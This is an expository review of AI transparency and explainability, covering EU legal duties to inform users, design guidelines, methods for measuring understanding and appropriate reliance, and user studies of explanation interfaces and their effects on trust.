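An assessor only has to decide whether the property at each level is demonstrably present. Winfield and colleagues apply this test to RoboTED, an imaginary robot teddy bear with cameras for eyes and a chatbot for conversation. It reaches levels 1 and 2 for users because it comes with a manual for parents and an online visual guide for parents and children. It reaches level 1 for the general public because it announces that it is a robot when it wakes up.

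The scale can also guide a design before anyone builds it. An imaginary maker of robot vacuum cleaners for hospitals decides that its users need levels 1 and 2. It records that they do not need levels 3 or 4 because the robot has few behaviours and indicates them with lights and sounds. Recording the reason for stopping at a level seems a good habit, since a reviewer can then disagree with it.

The test's simplicity is also its main weakness. A "why" button counts as present whether or not anyone understands the answer, and a manual counts even if nobody reads it. A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so Winfield and colleagues warn that it would be misleading to say only that a system complies. They also admit that explanations can make people overconfident, so a higher level is not always an improvement. None of the user levels requires that users have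 any control over the system, so someone with a level 5 explanation may be able to follow everything it does without being able to change any of it.

Schor and colleagues tested the standard on designers, its intended readers, with a questionnaire and then interviews. They used a broad definition of designers that includes developers, operators and people who buy systems. Participants thought transparency was important and hard to implement, and they welcomed help, but many did not find the standard's recommendations particularly appropriate.

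### Duties in European law

Companies can usually ignore a standard unless a contract or law requires them to follow it. The EU's AI Act relies on standards, and their late arrival has already delayed part of the Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites the slow preparation of standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. Its amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. The table lists the main duties to inform users under EU law and their current dates.

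| Provision | Duty | Who benefits | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Make a high-risk system's output interpretable and supply instructions | Organisations that deploy it | 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Disclose that a person is dealing with AI; mark synthetic content | People who meet the system or its output | 2 August 2026; for marking by older systems, 2 December 2026 |
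| AI Act, Article 86 | Explain the system's role in a decision | People whom the decision significantly affects | 2 August 2026, with a complication |
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | State the main parameters of a recommender and any options to change them | Users of online platforms | 17 February 2024 |
| Digital Services Act, Article 38 | Offer recommendations that do not rely on profiling | Users of very large platforms and search engines | Late August 2023 for the first ones the Commission designated |
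| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Give meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision | People subject to the decision | 25 May 2018 |

Article 13 requires suppliers to be transparent to the organisations that use their systems, but it provides nothing for the individuals those systems assess. If a bank buys a system to assess loan applicants, the supplier must enable the bank to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must cover matters such as accuracy, known limitations and human oversight.

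Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* requires the bank to give the applicant "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the applicant considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

However, this right depends on rules that do not yet apply. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the amendments postpone sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter to December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that obligations the amendments do not address keep their dates, so the right seems to have applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed, so it is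 doubtful whether the loan applicant could rely on it today.

Article 50 also covers ordinary chatbots. Providers must ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. They must also mark generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, adds that the deadlines for the other disclosure duties were not extended. These disclosures tell people that AI is involved but do not explain how it reached its output.

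The Digital Services Act is more specific about recommendation feeds. Platforms must explain in plain language which criteria matter most in choosing what a user sees, and why those matter more than others. This explanation goes in the terms and conditions, where few people will see it. Article 27 puts control closer to where users want it. If a platform offers several ways of ordering content, users must be able to switch between them from the part of the interface where that content appears. However, the article does not require platforms to offer any options. Article 38 does, but it requires only one option without profiling, which lets users avoid a user model but does not help them correct it.

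The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified the GDPR provision, the oldest of these rules, in February 2025 with its ruling in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer's finances as too weak. The customer wanted to know how the agency had reached that rating.

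The court held that the person must receive a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that a company might satisfy the rule by telling people how far different personal data would have led to a different result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on each side.

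Research on explanations distinguishes soundness, which is how truthfully an explanation describes what the system did, from completeness, which is how much of the system's working it covers. The court requires soundness, since the explanation has to concern the procedure the company really used, but it treats too much completeness as a fault. The suggested explanation corresponds to the XAI Question Bank category on what would have to change to produce a different result.

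### Guidance for designers

In 2019 Saleema Amershi and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, published 18 guidelines for human-AI interaction. They gathered more than 150 recommendations from industry and research, then merged and reworded them over several rounds of evaluation. In one round, 49 design practitioners each looked for examples of the guidelines in one of 20 popular products. They reported just over 300 cases where a product followed a guideline and nearly as many where a product broke one.

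The guidelines follow the course of a person's dealings with a system:

- At the start, make clear what the system can do and how well it can do it.
- During use, time services to suit the user's activity, show relevant information, respect social norms and avoid reinforcing bias.
- When the system is wrong, make it easy to summon, dismiss and correct, limit its services when it is unsure of the user's goal, and make clear why it acted as it did.
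- Over time, remember recent interactions, learn from behaviour, change cautiously, invite specific feedback, show the consequences of users' actions, offer global controls and announce changes.

Several of these guidelines would have helped the user of the dictation system. A designer who followed the advice on consequences would show whether the program had learned anything when the user retyped "site". The list is stronger on control than IEEE 7001, but it has a gap in scrutability because none of the 18 guidelines calls for showing people what the system has inferred about them. Jane could have efficient corrections and global controls and still never discover the Flipper entry.

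Guidelines also leave open which facts about a complicated system are worth explaining. Eiband and colleagues proposed a staged process for this in 2018 and developed it with a commercial fitness coach, an app that generates personal workout plans. The team works through five stages:

1. Experts describe how the system works, which establishes what there is to explain.
2. Interviews reveal how users think it works.
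3. The team compares the two accounts and decides which parts users want and need to know. The result is a target mental model.
4. Designers build and revise prototypes that might convey the target.
5. A test with users shows whether their mental models have moved towards it.

The third stage matters most because it lets the designer leave things out. Users of a workout app may care how it reacts when they rate a session as too hard, and not at all about the software that stores their answer. The stage also sets a target for the evaluation in stage 5. Evaluators can set a natural pass mark when testing whether users know that their rating affects next week's plan, but not when testing "understanding" in general. The risk is that a company chooses the target and might leave out a fact that users would object to if they knew it.

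### Tests of understanding, and what people report

In a comprehension test, people answer questions about the system, and the researchers already know the correct answers. Users of the fitness coach might have to say which of four pieces of information it uses to plan a session. In a prediction test, people say what the system will do with a particular input. In a counterfactual version, they see an input and its output, then say how the output would change if one detail of the input were different. With either type of test, researchers compare people who saw explanations with people who did not.

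The choice of cases can invalidate such a test. If a spam filter lets through 80% of messages, a participant who always predicts "not spam" scores 80% without understanding the filter. Accurate systems cause a similar problem, because people can predict most of their outputs by working out the correct answer. The test therefore needs many cases in which the system is wrong. Researchers must also ensure that an explanation doesn't reveal the output. One way is to let people study explanations of some cases and then ask them to predict the outputs for other cases without explanations.

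Someone who can predict what a system will do may still use it badly. In 2020, Zana Buçinca and colleagues evaluated the same kinds of explanation with two sorts of task, predicting what an AI would decide and making decisions with its help. The results of the prediction task did not carry over to the decision task. Prediction tests measure knowledge of the system, but they are a poor substitute for watching people do the work it is meant to support.

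Questionnaires are a relatively easy way to measure perceived transparency and perceived control. Robert Hoffman and colleagues' explanation satisfaction scale of 2018 has people rate statements about whether an explanation was detailed enough, seemed complete and showed them how to use the system. ResQue, a questionnaire for recommender systems that Pearl Pu, Li Chen and Rong Hu published in 2011, includes statements about understanding why items were recommended and feeling in control of one's taste profile. These perceptions matter because a person who feels lost may stop using a system even if its explanations are good.

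Users' ratings of their own understanding are unreliable evidence of actual understanding, because people are bad at judging how well they understand things. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out how each device worked, step by step. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain the devices, an effect the researchers called the illusion of explanatory depth. In 2021 Michael Chromik and colleagues found a similar effect among people without technical training who had studied explanations of an AI model's individual predictions. These participants became less confident in their understanding once the researchers examined it.

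A designer who relies on ratings alone could favor explanations that only sound good. It is safer to ask users to rate their understanding, test their comprehension, and then ask for the rating again. A first rating much higher than the test score suggests that the explanation has created an illusion of understanding.

In a usability test, a handful of participants attempt realistic tasks, often thinking aloud, while an observer notes each problem they run into. Evaluators then rate how serious the problems are, commonly on Nielsen's scale from 0 (not a usability problem) to 4 (a catastrophe that the developers must fix before release), with cosmetic, minor and major problems in between. The rating combines how often a problem occurs, how much it hinders people, and whether it keeps bothering them after they know about it.

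The explanation link in the Sydney teaching system was hard to find. This problem was frequent, since most of the five participants needed help, and serious, since anyone who failed to find the link never saw the explanation. But it would probably not persist, because people who have found a link once can usually find it again. One evaluator might rate the problem a 3 and another a 2, which is why Nielsen advises averaging several independent ratings.

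### Appropriate reliance

The measures so far concern what people know and how easily they find it. For systems that give advice, it is often more important to test whether people follow the advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, which researchers call appropriate reliance. Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed a way to measure this in 2023. Participants answer a question alone, see the AI's advice, and then give a final answer. The informative cases are those in which either the participant's first answer or the AI's advice was right, but not both.

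*Relative AI reliance* measures how often a user switches to the AI's answer when the user's first answer was wrong and the AI's is right. *Relative self-reliance* measures how often a user keeps their first answer when it was right and the AI's is wrong. Both are proportions from 0 to 1, and a user with perfect judgement would score 1 on each.

Suppose that a doctor reads 100 scans with the help of an AI system.

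| Doctor's first answer | AI's advice | Scans | Doctor's final answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |

The doctor's relative AI reliance is 15/20, or 0.75, and relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 0.40. The doctor over-relies on the AI, accepting most good advice but also giving up six out of ten correct answers when the AI is wrong. A doctor with the scores reversed would under-rely on the AI by rejecting too much good advice.

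The problem would not be visible from overall accuracy, because the doctor improves from 70 correct answers alone to 79 with the AI. Copying the AI every time would give 80, with a relative AI reliance of 1 and a relative self-reliance of 0. Perfect judgement about when to switch would give 90.

The two scores also show whether the doctor can tell good advice from bad. The doctor switched in 21 of the 30 disagreements, or 70%. Random switching at that rate would have meant accepting about 14 of the 20 good pieces of advice and rejecting about 3 of the 10 bad ones. The doctor did only one better in each group. Random switching produces two scores that add up to about 1, whatever the switching rate. Here they add up to 1.15, so the doctor's judgement about the advice is barely better than chance.

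Self-reliance is hard to measure when the AI system is accurate, because few cases qualify. With only ten cases, a score of 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.17 to 0.69. Researchers also need to know the right answer, so the method doesn't work for matters of taste such as film recommendations. Having to commit to an answer first may also make people think harder than they would in ordinary use.

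### Four checks for scrutability

Scrutability has no widely used scale, and the questionnaires that mention control mostly measure how people feel. But Kay's account is specific enough to base a test on. Each of Jane's questions about Mynews becomes a task for a participant, with an outcome an observer can verify.

| Check | Task for Jane | Evidence of success |
|---|---|---|
| See what the system holds | Find the interests stored about her and say what they mean | Her list matches the stored user model |
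| Trace its source | Say why Flipper films are among them | Her answer matches the system's records |
| Change it | Remove the interest | The stored value changes and stays changed |
| See the effect | Say what the removal did to her headlines | The headlines change as intended, and she can tell |

The checks distinguish systems that might otherwise look alike. A thumbs-down button fails the first two checks, and a slider connected to nothing fails the third, even if users rate it highly for perceived control. A page that gives a plausible but invented source for the Flipper entry would fail the second check because its explanation is unsound.

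The last check takes the most care because a news page changes from day to day even without an edit. Suppose six of Jane's 20 headlines concern animal films, and only one does the morning after she removes that interest. An identical profile without the edit shows four that morning, so the edit accounts for a drop of three headlines, not five. Researchers use the term steerability for how far a user's edit or instruction moves the output in the intended direction. Evaluators should also look for side effects, such as the disappearance of all film news.

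European data protection law supports some of these checks. People have the rights Kay cited, to see their personal data and any available information about its source, and also the right to have inaccurate data corrected. How correction should work is less clear when the entry is a guess about someone's tastes. These rights also do not guarantee that Jane can see how her correction affected the next page.

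An evaluation should report how many people succeed at these tasks when asked and, separately, how many use the controls unprompted, because people who can do the tasks may not do them in practice. A laboratory test of Amazon's page for editing recommendations would not have revealed how few customers used it. Unprompted use matters more on the pragmatic view of scrutability, and success when asked matters more on the normative view.

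### How seldom researchers test with people

Most research on explanations skips these tests. Meike Nauta and colleagues reviewed more than 300 papers that introduced explanation methods at major AI conferences between 2014 and 2020. Only one in five evaluated its method with users, and one in three offered only a few examples that looked convincing. In 2025 Ashley Suh and colleagues searched about 18,000 papers on explainability and found human studies in roughly 0.7%.

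The two figures differ so much mainly because the researchers counted different things. Nauta's group read papers that proposed a method. Suh's group searched by keyword, which misses some studies, and the collection it searched included many papers with no new method to test. One in five is probably the fairer estimate for new methods, but that still leaves four in five such papers with no direct evidence that their explanations helped people understand anything.

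A test can involve people and still be a poor one. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) included 82 user studies from medicine. Among the papers they rejected at the last stage, 39 had not evaluated the explanation itself. Another 18 had used participants without relevant knowledge, such as people with no medical background judging predictions about breast cancer.

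Researchers who run proper studies mostly measure understanding, trust and performance, but Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found no consensus on how to define or measure what matters in an explanation. Two studies can both report that an explanation improved understanding, even if one gave people a prediction test and the other asked them whether they felt they understood.

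## Explanation interfaces and what people understand from them

An explanation interface shows users why or how a system produced an output. Designers build one in several steps, and a poor choice at any step can mislead users about the system.

### From an output to an explanation

Suppose a bank's model scores applications for a higher credit limit from 0 to 100, and the bank approves those that score 60 or more. The average applicant scores 62. One applicant scores 55, so the bank refuses the application, and this refusal is the output to explain.

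The designer then needs a way to extract reasons from the model. Feature weights measure how much each fact about the applicant raised or lowered the score relative to a reference point, here the average applicant. Similar cases are past applications with similar figures, along with their outcomes. A counterfactual is a change to the facts, usually a small one, that would have changed the decision.

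In this invented model, the average applicant scores 62 and uses 40% of their available credit. This applicant uses 80%, and each extra percentage point lowers the score by 0.4 points, so credit use subtracts 16. Having two more years of credit history than average adds 4, and having no late payments, where the average applicant has one, adds 5. The score is therefore 62 − 16 + 4 + 5 = 55. These contributions are exact because the model only adds them up. In a neural network, the effect of one fact can depend on all the others, so methods such as SHAP average it over many combinations of facts.

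Next the designer selects which facts to show. An explanation can include all of them if the model uses three, but if it uses hundreds, the designer has to leave some out and might show only the few with the largest effects. Finally, the designer chooses a form, such as a sentence, a bar chart or a dialogue in which the user asks questions. The table shows three explanations of the same refusal.

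| Question | Method | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the bank refuse? | Feature weights | You scored 55 and needed 60. High credit use cost you 16 points; your history and payments added 9. |
| Why didn't it approve? | Counterfactual | You would have scored 60 if you had used 67.5% of your credit. |
| What if I cut my credit use to 50%? | Running the model again | You would score 67, and the bank would approve. |

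A designer can also show many "what if" answers at once with an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, which plots the score as one fact varies and the rest stay fixed. For this applicant, the curve would fall from 87 with no credit in use to 47 with all available credit in use.

Each of these answers leaves something out, and readers tend to fill the gap without noticing. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a neural network that scored similar applications. Participants generally understood what an explanation showed, but when they wanted information it did not contain, they often made up a plausible answer, for example by treating the shape of an ICE curve as evidence of how important the plotted fact was.

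Offering more explanations did not reliably correct these mistakes, whether a dashboard displayed them or a chatbot matched an explanation to each question. The researchers therefore built a chatbot that first points out why the current explanation cannot support the user's conclusion, then gives one that answers the question. In an online study with 316 people, this chatbot significantly improved participants' ability to recognise unsupported conclusions.

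### Do "why" and "why not" help?

In 2009 Brian Lim, Anind Dey and Daniel Avrahami tested several types of explanation on more than 200 people. Participants saw examples of a context-aware system's behavior with automatically generated explanations, then answered questions about how the system worked. "Why" explanations led to better understanding. People given "why not" explanations understood less than those given "why" explanations, but still performed adequately. This may be because a "why not" explanation requires the reader to keep two outcomes in mind and work out how they differ.

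Counterfactuals are a popular way to answer "why not", but the evidence for them is mixed. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) notes that people who see them consistently feel that they understand a system better, while several studies that tested understanding found no improvement. Those studies used counterfactuals with a single value. In the 2026 experiment, people who saw a range of values understood the model significantly better than people who had no explanation. A range probably helps because it shows where the boundary lies. With a single value, an applicant who reads that 50% credit use would have been enough can't tell whether 60% would have been too.

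### Soundness and completeness

An explanation can be unsound, meaning untrue, or incomplete, meaning it leaves things out. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues treated soundness and completeness as separate properties in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013). If the bank mentioned only credit use, its explanation would be sound but incomplete. If it claimed to refuse everyone who uses more than 67.5% of their credit, the explanation would be unsound, because the model has no such rule.

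The researchers built a music recommender with several steps to explain. Each participant named five artists. The program found the 15 most similar users among about 200,000 on the music site Last.fm and picked 20 other artists those users listened to. It then used 100 decision trees to choose songs by those artists, with each tree voting on whether the participant would like a song. Seventeen people without a computer science background listened to up to eight recommended songs, read explanations on paper, and said why they thought the program had chosen each one.

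Kulesza and colleagues reduced soundness by replacing the real trees with a simpler model that approximated them. They reduced completeness by showing fewer of the similar listeners and leaving out other information, such as a flowchart of the whole process.

| Soundness | Completeness | Explanation of the song choice | Similar listeners shown | Flowchart | Participants' understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
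| High | High | Sample of the real trees | 15 | Yes | Three of the four best scores |
| Medium | Medium | One simplified tree | 10 | No | Mostly among the lowest scores |
| High | Low | Sample of the real trees | 5 | No | Among the worst |
| Low | High | A rule using one song feature | 15 | Yes | Second-highest average |

Each participant's score was the number of correct statements they made about the recommender minus the number of incorrect ones, converted to a scale from 0 to 10. The highest score was 8.4. The result surprised the researchers, who had expected the medium version to strike the right balance and the fullest version to overload people.

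They concluded that completeness matters more than soundness, partly because fewer participants understood how the program chose artists as soundness increased. That comparison is unfair because everyone given explanations with low soundness got the most complete ones, while about half of those given explanations with high soundness got the least complete ones. In fairer comparisons between groups that differed in only one property, participants with highly sound explanations did much better when these were also complete, and those with highly complete explanations did better when these were also sound. Both properties therefore seem to help, though with four or five people in a group this is only suggestive.

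Soundness also had a drawback, because people who saw the real trees expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail about twice as often as the others. But some participants who saw the one-feature rule distrusted the explanation, because they found it implausible that the program kept choosing songs for their loudness.

All 17 participants had a full list of the song features the program used, yet each assumed at some point that it used a feature that wasn't on the list, such as the singer's tone of voice.

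In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of soundness alone with 200 people. A simulated AI sorted line charts into two classes, and a highlight marked the stretch of the line that supposedly determined the class. The highlight matched the true stretch exactly for one group and overlapped it by 85%, 70% or 55% for the others. Participants practised on 20 charts with feedback, then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more without feedback. The charts were artificial, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge.

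Predictions were less accurate at 70% overlap than at 100%, but no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Less sound highlights mainly reduced the number of participants who worked out the rule. Even with a perfect highlight, only some participants predicted well above chance, so a completely truthful explanation can still fail to teach many readers anything.

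Some participants predicted the AI's answers well but described the wrong pattern when asked what it had used, so a good score on a prediction test does not guarantee a correct mental model. Participants' ratings of the explanations tracked their own accuracy only when the highlights were fully correct. This is a problem for designers, who most want users to notice when an explanation is unsound.

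### How much to show, and when

More detail in an explanation can reassure some users and unsettle others. In *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) observed this with the E-meter, a web page that estimates how positive or negative a piece of writing is while the person types. It adds up weights for 600 words, and its estimate differs from the writer's own mood rating by about 16 points out of 100 on average. One version shows only a gauge for the whole text. The other also colours each word the model recognises, from green for positive to red for negative.

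In the first study, 12 students wrote about an emotional experience while thinking aloud. Only half of those who saw just the gauge formed an accurate idea of how the system worked, and one wondered whether it was reacting to tone of voice. Showing the coloured words afterwards cleared up some of this confusion. But another student had assumed that the program simply compared the number of positive and negative words, and the colours did not fit that theory.

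The second study assigned 41 people to one version or the other. Springer and Whittaker measured the gap between each person's rating of their text and the gauge's rating. Among people who saw only the gauge, a larger gap went with a much lower opinion of the system's accuracy (a correlation of −0.90). Among those who saw the coloured words, the gap made no significant difference. Compared with the gauge alone, the colours improved people's opinion of the system when it had misjudged their text and worsened it when it had judged the text correctly. In their regression, the effect changed direction at a gap of about 1.3 steps on the rating scale.

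When the colours exposed mistakes in individual words, people thought less of the E-meter. One participant wrote "I was not thrilled" and saw it treat "thrilled" as very positive. The E-meter cannot handle negation, so the lower opinion was at least partly deserved. The study measured how accurate people thought the system was, and that rating can fall because they understand the system better.

In *Progressive Disclosure*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) had 74 people try two versions of the system, one with only a gauge and one that also coloured words. Beforehand, participants expected the coloured words to make the system more accurate. Afterwards, 37 preferred the version with coloured words and 37 preferred the gauge alone. Some found the colours distracting, although a workload questionnaire showed no difference between the versions. About a quarter of those who preferred the gauge did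 so because they mistakenly thought it took the whole context into account, but both versions used the same word weights.

To suit both kinds of user, the researchers proposed showing detail in stages. In the E-meter, each press of a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" would reveal more:

1. At first the user sees only the gauge.
2. A sentence explains that the rating comes from the positive and negative weights of the words.
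3. The few words with the most influence appear in colour.
4. The remaining words appear in colour.
5. Further presses describe the training data and the model.

The idea came partly from a student who saw the coloured words, asked whether clicking the button again would show more, and was disappointed that it would not. Springer and Whittaker did not test the full sequence, and they say that simple feedback at the start can hide the system's errors. Hidden errors do little harm in a mood gauge, but a user who has to act on the output needs to know about likely errors before pressing anything.

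Later studies support providing detail on demand, with some qualifications. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an interface that labels manipulative tactics in chatbot messages. Users wanted to see the specifics only on request, but they engaged less when the information took more effort to reach. The designers therefore made one disclosure compulsory, delayed it until users had had time to read the message, and left later ones optional.

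People also want different amounts of detail at different moments. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) asked chatbot users how they wanted to learn about system prompts, the instructions a company gives a chatbot before the user types anything. Summaries were the most popular choice for the start of a new chat, while 47% chose the complete prompt for the settings page.

Specialists may want more detailed explanations from the start. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), eight people who mark brief awakenings in sleep recordings used an AI system with explanations. Six preferred explanations with a medium level of detail, two preferred detailed ones, and nobody chose the brief version.

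### A laptop advisor built for transparency

*Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?* (Schott, Hienert and Kern, 2026) tested a shopping chatbot whose explanations were sound and detailed. A customer describes the laptop they want, and the chatbot turns this into requirements for brand, price, screen size, storage, memory and graphics. It also explains how it interpreted the request, for example by stating that modern games need a dedicated graphics chip. A fixed procedure then removes unsuitable laptops from the catalogue and ranks the rest, penalising each one for every requirement it misses. The language model only writes the descriptions, so it cannot influence the order.

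A button labelled "Why this ranking?" opens an explanation for up to three laptops. The explanation has a written summary and a radar chart, which plots how well each laptop meets each requirement on axes arranged like spokes. Another click adds a table of the exact penalties with a legend.

Seven people in the UK, aged 24 to 71, used the chatbot in video calls of about 40 minutes while thinking aloud. They first searched for a laptop of their own choice. Next they looked for an MSI gaming laptop at about £600 and explored the ranking explanation. Finally they began looking for an £800 Lenovo for work, but were then told to look instead for a fast HP under £600 with more storage.

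The seven participants gave the advisor an average score of 4.36 out of 5 on a chatbot usability questionnaire, and six said they would use or try such an advisor. But the researchers found seven problems in the recordings and rated them from 1 (minor) to 4 (critical).

| Problem | Severity | Participants affected |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking explanation hard to interpret | 3 | 4 |
| Features hard to find and navigate | 2 | 5 |
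| Too little control and tailoring | 2 | 4 |
| Unclear which laptop ranked first | 2 | 2 |
| Summaries of web reviews not credible | 2 | 2 |
| Voice input cut off after a pause | 2 | 2 |
| Chatbot lost track of laptops just discussed | 2 | 2 |

The feature meant to make the system transparent thus caused its most severe problem. Two participants praised the ranking or its explanation, but others did not understand the penalties. One thought a higher number should mean a better laptop. Another asked "why is the price penalty given as 34%?" and would have preferred the raw figures. The radar chart was also hard to read with three laptops overlaid.

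The penalties confused people because they were meant for sorting laptops, and their units only make sense inside the program's formula. Shoppers think in pounds and gigabytes. A shopper who sees only "34%" can't tell whether the laptop costs 34% more than the budget or whether price accounts for 34% of its total penalty. "£70 over your budget" would be less faithful to the calculation but much easier to use. This is another example of the gulf of evaluation, because the display describes the program accurately but people can't relate it to their own goal.

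One participant complained that a laptop was ranked lower because of its storage, which they had never mentioned. Here the table worked as intended, exposing a requirement that the chatbot had inferred. Schott and colleagues suggest that users should be able to confirm or correct such inferences. They also propose replacing the radar chart and using scores for how well each laptop matches instead of penalties, but they have not yet tested a new version.

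Seven people are enough to find common problems. If a problem affects a proportion *p* of users, the chance that at least one of *n* participants runs into it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Jakob Nielsen and Thomas Landauer, who worked out this approach in 1993, found that one participant revealed about 31% of the problems on average. At that rate, seven people would reveal about 93% of them. But a problem that affects one user in ten has only about a 52% chance of appearing in a test with seven people.

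The study is good evidence that exact penalties can confuse people, but with only seven participants it provides little evidence of how common the problem is. Four out of seven is 57%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 25% to 84%. The severity ratings are also uncertain, because one researcher assigned them all, and the instructions sent participants to an explanation that many shoppers might never open.

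### Speech translation and language-model internals

Two other studies from 2026 tested how well people understand more complex systems. *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people could learn where a translation system fails. Participants heard French sentences, read the machine's English translations, and decided which sentences to send to a professional. A separate program then used the resulting text to answer a reading question. A correct answer earned up to 12 points, with a deduction for each sentence sent. Participants lost six points if they missed an error that led to a wrong answer. The best strategy was therefore to send only the sentences with errors that would lead to a wrong answer.

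A third of the 45 participants had no explanation. Another third saw the system's transcription of the French alongside the English, and the rest saw the English with suspected errors highlighted.

| Explanation | Average final score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9 | 64.6% |
| Transcription | 49.8 | 68.0% |
| Highlighted errors | 38.5 | 70.0% |

Highlights produced the most correct answers and the lowest scores, because people often sent every highlighted sentence without learning which errors mattered. The transcription shows an intermediate step, so a reader with some French can notice that the system misheard a word and see how that led to a bad translation. It helped people with intermediate French most, raising their average score from 30 to 57. Fluent speakers scored lower with it, possibly because they listened less carefully.

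These subgroups had only four to seven people each, so the pattern by language skill is tentative. The highlights were also better than most real ones would be, because the software that produced them had access to a correct version of the text.

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a tool meant to explain what happens inside a language model. ELIA shows a heatmap of which words in a prompt influenced the answer, a 3D map that compares the prompt with known kinds of task, and a graph of the internal features involved. For "The capital of France is", the heatmap marks "France" as influential, and the graph shows features for geographical knowledge becoming active in the model's later layers. A second AI model writes a plain-language explanation of each chart.

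Eighteen computer science undergraduates answered three multiple-choice questions on each page. Novices averaged 95% and the most experienced students 100%. The researchers found no significant link between experience and score, and concluded that the tool had lowered the barrier for beginners. But the questions may have been easy, and with nearly everyone close to full marks, the test could hardly have detected a gap. Because every student had the AI-written text, it is also unclear how much that text contributed.

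The students' opinions of the charts varied more. They liked the 3D map and found the heatmap confusing. The written explanations of the heatmaps were also the least accurate. When Eidt and Feldhus checked individual claims against the underlying data, about 11% of the heatmap claims failed, compared with 3% or 4% for the other two kinds of chart. A reader who finds a chart hard to follow is likely to rely on the text beside it and can't easily tell when that text is wrong.

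## What explanations do to trust and decisions

Companies and regulators often defend explanations by arguing that people will trust a system they understand and make better use of it. Trust and reliance are separate outcomes. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, while reliance is behaviour, such as accepting advice one would otherwise have rejected. An increase in either is an improvement only if the system warrants it.

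Researchers disagree about how explanations affect people's reliance on a system. Some think explanations mostly persuade, because any reason makes an output seem more acceptable. Others think they help people check outputs, provided that checking takes less work than doing the task from scratch. The two views differ most when the system is wrong. Persuasion would lead people to accept more of its wrong outputs as well as its right ones, whereas checking would lead them to reject more of the wrong ones.

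### Persuading and informing in early recommenders

In 2000 Jonathan Herlocker, Joseph Konstan and John Riedl compared 21 kinds of explanation for film recommendations. They worked with MovieLens, which predicts a user's ratings from those of users with similar tastes. Seventy-eight users saw recommendations with each kind of explanation and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to see the film.

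The most persuasive explanation, a simple bar chart that sorted the neighbours' ratings into a few groups from bad to good, averaged 5.25. A sentence about how often MovieLens had been right for the user came close, at 5.19. Recommendations with no extra information averaged about 4.5, and some explanations did worse, including a more complex graph of the neighbours' ratings and similarity (4.36). The researchers had asked people whether they wanted to see a film, but not whether they would enjoy it.

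Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney studied that second question in 2005 with a book recommender and 34 participants. As in Tintarev and Masthoff's later studies, people rated each book twice, first from the explanation alone. A chart of neighbours' ratings made people overestimate books by about three-quarters of a point on a five-point scale. Explanations that listed keywords from the book, or the user's earlier ratings that had influenced the recommendation, produced no such bias on average.

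The style of explanation that was most persuasive for films was also the one that misled people about books. A recommender picks items that the neighbours liked, so a chart of their ratings will nearly always look good. The chart can be accurate and still give the user little information about whether a particular book is worth reading.

Cramer, Evers and colleagues (2008) studied a system that suggests artworks, and measured trust in it separately from acceptance of its suggestions. Sixty people each used one of three versions. One gave no reasons, another showed which properties a suggestion shared with works the person had liked, and the third showed how certain the system was. People who saw the reasons accepted more of the suggestions but did not trust the system more, and the certainty ratings affected neither acceptance nor trust.

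In a companion paper, *The effects of transparency on perceived and actual competence of a content-based recommender* (2008), people's opinions of the system's competence were related to its actual performance only among those who saw the reasons. This suggests that the reasons did more than persuade. If they helped some users notice that the system was working badly for them, average trust had no reason to rise, and a designer who measured only trust would have judged the explanations a failure.

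### Violated expectations and empty reasons

People seem to want an explanation most when an outcome goes against them. *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) studied this in an online course where students graded each other's essays and an algorithm corrected for harsh or generous graders. Of the 103 students, some saw only their final grade, others also read how the algorithm adjusted grades, and the rest read this and saw the individual marks behind their own grade.

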